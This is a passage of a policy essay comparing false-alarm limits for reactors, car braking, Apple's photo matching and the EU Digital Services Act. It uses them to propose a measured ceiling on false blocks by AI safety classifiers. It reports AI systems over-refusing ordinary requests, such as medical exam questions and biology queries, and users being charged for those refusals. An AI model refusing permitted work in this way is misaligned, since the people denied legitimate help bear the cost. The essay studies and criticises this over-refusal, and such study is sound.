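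The indicator counts necessary shutdowns as well as spurious ones, which can make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor that has already had three shutdowns that year. In 2000, industry representatives told the NRC that including manual scrams, the emergency shutdowns that operators trigger themselves, could send the wrong message. A limit on all of an AI classifier's blocks would similarly encourage the company to let doubtful requests through, so a limit should count only false blocks.

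For a related indicator, scrams with complications, the regulator couldn't connect the count to the chance of reactor core damage. It therefore set a single threshold by identifying plants that stood out from industry norms, according to a 2026 document on the NRC website.

That method would suit AI classifiers, since nobody has reliable figures for C_miss or C_false. In the medical exam tests, for example, Fable 5 refused a far larger share of the questions than two older Claude models and GPT-5. A regulator could ask Anthropic to explain the gap without knowing the ideal rate. But Anthropic could reply that a more capable model needs stricter safeguards. And if every company blocked too much, none would stand out.

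### Braking for a steel plate

The US limit on false braking specifies the measurement more strictly but covers much less. An automatic emergency braking system applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't braked enough. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. The car approaches a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks in one test, and drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart in the other. The system must add less than 0.25 g to whatever braking the driver does. Braking at 0.25 g for one second would slow a car by about 9 km/h.

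In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety agency NHTSA limits how hard a car may brake in two situations known to cause false alarms, but not how often it brakes falsely in ordinary traffic. A system that mistook one steel plate in 10,000 for an obstacle would almost certainly pass. NHTSA calls the tests a baseline and warns that a car with excessive false activations may have a safety defect even if it passes.

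Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero, because braking at 0.25 g is noticeable to passengers and could confuse the driver. NHTSA refused because testers can't easily distinguish very gentle braking from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and because such braking is unlikely to cause a crash.

Industry groups objected that a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular test. NHTSA replied that it should still test some situations even though it couldn't test them all. It also considered requiring cars to record data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen pointed out that judging whether the braking was justified would usually require camera footage, which most cars had no room to store. An AI company that keeps conversations has the equivalent of that footage, so it could check a sample of its classifier's real errors instead of relying on staged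 tests.

The same rule is much stricter about misses. A car must not touch the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow some low-speed contact with the dummy, partly because this would reduce false braking. John Bozzella, who leads their trade association, warned in letters quoted by Automotive Fleet that driving under the rule would become "unpredictable, erratic". Carmakers have an interest in a weaker rule, but a strict limit on one kind of error does make it harder to meet a limit on the other.

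The rule also bans an off switch for ordinary drivers, except in situations such as towing, and requires the system to return to its normal setting each time the car starts. The limit on false braking therefore matters more, because drivers can't turn off a system that keeps braking unnecessarily.

Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal on 24 November 2026 to move the deadline to 2031, but the extension isn't final, despite the title. The agency said the technology had progressed less than expected, and it asked for data on false braking and its dangers. Carmakers have also challenged the rule in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

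### One account in a trillion

Apple published the most ambitious of these limits in August 2021, for software that would check photos uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple (2021) promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Among a billion accounts, the expected number wrongly flagged would therefore be less than 0.001.

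Apple's software compared a kind of fingerprint of each photo with the fingerprints of known images. Apple tested it on 100 million other photos and found three false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate. It described this margin as "two orders of magnitude", which would be 100 times.

Apple could promise such a low rate of false alarms because it planned to act only after about 30 matches on one account. If false matches were independent, an account would need nearly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. Once an account passed the threshold, human reviewers would look at low-resolution copies of the matched images before Apple disabled the account or reported it. But the threshold also meant that Apple would miss someone with only a few known images.

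The calculation depends heavily on false matches being independent, as the voting formulas for sensors do. Suppose one account in ten million holds 30 near-identical photos that all falsely match an image in the database. The rate of wrongly flagged accounts, before human review, would then be 100,000 times Apple's limit. Outsiders couldn't judge how likely this was. Open Privacy complained that outsiders knew nothing about the test photos except that a small share were pornographic.

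An AI company could borrow the idea for account suspensions, since one mistaken flag shouldn't be enough to suspend someone. But it would have to allow for people whose work causes many flags. The biologist in the earlier example, with ten false blocks a day, would reach 30 in three days.

### Error rates and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to disclose errors in their automated moderation and handle complaints, but it sets no maximum error rate. Under Article 15, online services other than small firms must publish reports at least once a year that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and give accuracy figures for each official EU language. These figures can show, for example, that a tool is much less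 accurate in Maltese than in English.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Software alone can't decide the complaint, and the platform has to reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. A company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

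Complaints alone give a poor estimate of the error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users complain about 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. That is 30% of the disputed removals but only 1.5% of all removals. If the reversals were right, the error rate is at least 1.5%, because some people whose posts were wrongly removed never complained. Reviewing a random sample of removals would give a much better estimate.

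The Act probably doesn't cover an ordinary false block in a private conversation with an AI assistant. It defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide, and its complaint rules apply to services that spread such material to the public. When Fable refuses a biology question, it withholds its own answer from one person. An assistant that publishes posts on a social network is closer to what the Act covers. An assistant that searches the web may count as a search engine, but Article 20's duty to handle complaints applies only to platforms.

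A similar duty would still be useful for AI assistants, since Fable's feedback form doesn't lead to a decision. A right to complain would help most with suspensions and rejected applications for trusted access, where even a decision a week later has some value. It would do little for a student who needed an answer about cell division the same evening.

### No ceiling, and sometimes a bill

No major AI company appears to have published a ceiling on false blocks before releasing a classifier. Anthropic's figure of "under 5%" of sessions was a rate it had already observed, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.3-Codex included no number. Cunningham and colleagues fixed a refusal rate in advance, but only to compare designs in experiments. None of these commits a company to act if the rate turns out higher.

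Anthropic says it is working towards fewer false positives on Fable, again without a figure. For cybersecurity, it tells users on its help page to "expect high fallback rates" rather than committing to a ceiling. The company has a reasonable argument against a rigid ceiling, which could have delayed the stricter classifier that followed the Amazon report. A limit with an emergency exception would meet this objection.

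Under most of the other written limits, whoever controls the device bears some of the loss from false alarms. A plant loses production when its interlock trips needlessly, and a carmaker may have to recall cars that brake without reason. An AI company loses customers if it blocks too much, but the person whose work stops bears most of the immediate loss. In some cases that person is also charged for the refusal.

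Anthropic charges users when its classifiers for biology, AI development or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model) refuse a request before any output. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, including on cyber requests, the user pays for the input and the text produced so far.

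The weaker model's answer then costs extra, though Anthropic gives a credit for one part of the switch, which is reprocessing the conversation. A model can normally reuse its earlier processing of a long conversation, which makes the next message cheaper, but the fallback model has to process the whole conversation again.

"Lowest" compares Anthropic's categories only with each other, so most of the billed refusals could still go to harmless users. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches them all, but also blocks one harmless request in 10,000. About ten of every 11 billed refusals would then go to harmless users. A toxicologist with an honest question may also pay for a block that Anthropic considers correct.

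The charge may still be worthwhile as a deterrent to large-scale attacks. Anthropic could keep most of the deterrent effect and make the rule fairer by waiving the first few charges each month. Attackers would then have a reason to spread their attempts over many accounts, which takes more effort and gives the company something else to look for.

### A sample limit

A written limit for an AI classifier could combine the better parts of these examples. The wording below is for a company whose classifier refuses a request or sends it to a weaker model. The figures are placeholders.

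| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Limit | In any month, no more than 1% of the sessions in each user group may contain a false block. |
| Session | One conversation, over no more than 24 hours. |
| False block | A refusal or fallback where two outside reviewers, using a published standard, agree that a full answer would not have meaningfully helped anyone cause serious harm. The company reports blocks on honest dual-use work separately. |
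| User groups | Health, education, software, security and biology. The company assigns each account to its most common subject over the previous three months. |
| Sample | Each month, the reviewers read 400 flagged sessions from each group, chosen at random. |
| Consequence | The company publishes every result within 30 days. After a breach, it refunds that group's charges for refused requests and decides its complaints within one working day, until the group has had two months below the limit. |
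| Emergencies | After a launch or a serious jailbreak, the company may suspend the limit for up to 60 days if it announces this on the first day. |
| Misses | The classifier must keep catching at least the same share of a secret set of dangerous test requests, which an outside body holds. |

Suppose health users have 200,000 sessions in a month and the classifier flags 3,000 of them, or 1.5%. The reviewers read 400 of the flagged sessions and find false blocks in 360, or 90%. The estimated false-block rate is therefore 1.35% of all sessions, with a 95% interval of about 1.31% to 1.39%, and the company has broken its limit. A sample of 400 is enough because the company knows the exact number of flagged sessions from its logs. If the reviewers had drawn 400 sessions from all traffic, they would have found only about five false blocks.

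Measuring each group separately would show a high rate among biologists even if the overall average were low. Grouping by account also counts the blocks that biologists get while writing code. At a 1% rate, someone with 20 sessions a month has an 18% chance of at least one false block that month, if blocks are spread evenly within the group. The limit could probably be lower than 1% for health and education, and higher at first for security.

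A company that breaches the limit loses money and staff time, but it doesn't have to loosen the classifier at once, because a hurried change could let dangerous requests through. The test for misses prevents the easiest way to cheat, which is to block less of everything. A fixed set of test requests can't keep up with attackers who invent new wordings, so the outside body would have to renew it regularly.

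The company could choose the 1% itself, as a plant does under IEC 61511. That would be a modest first step and would let outsiders compare companies and spot outliers. But a plant bears the loss from its own spurious trips, while an AI company passes much of the loss to its users, so the case for giving someone else a say in the number is stronger for AI companies. A regulator could first require every company to publish a limit, then tighten the loosest ones.

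The sample may be the hardest part to carry out, because outside reviewers would have to read conversations about illnesses, unpublished research and unfixed security flaws. The sample would also exclude customers with zero data retention, unless they agreed to review their own flagged sessions by the same standard. Many of these customers are security teams, and false blocks on their work are among the most important to count.
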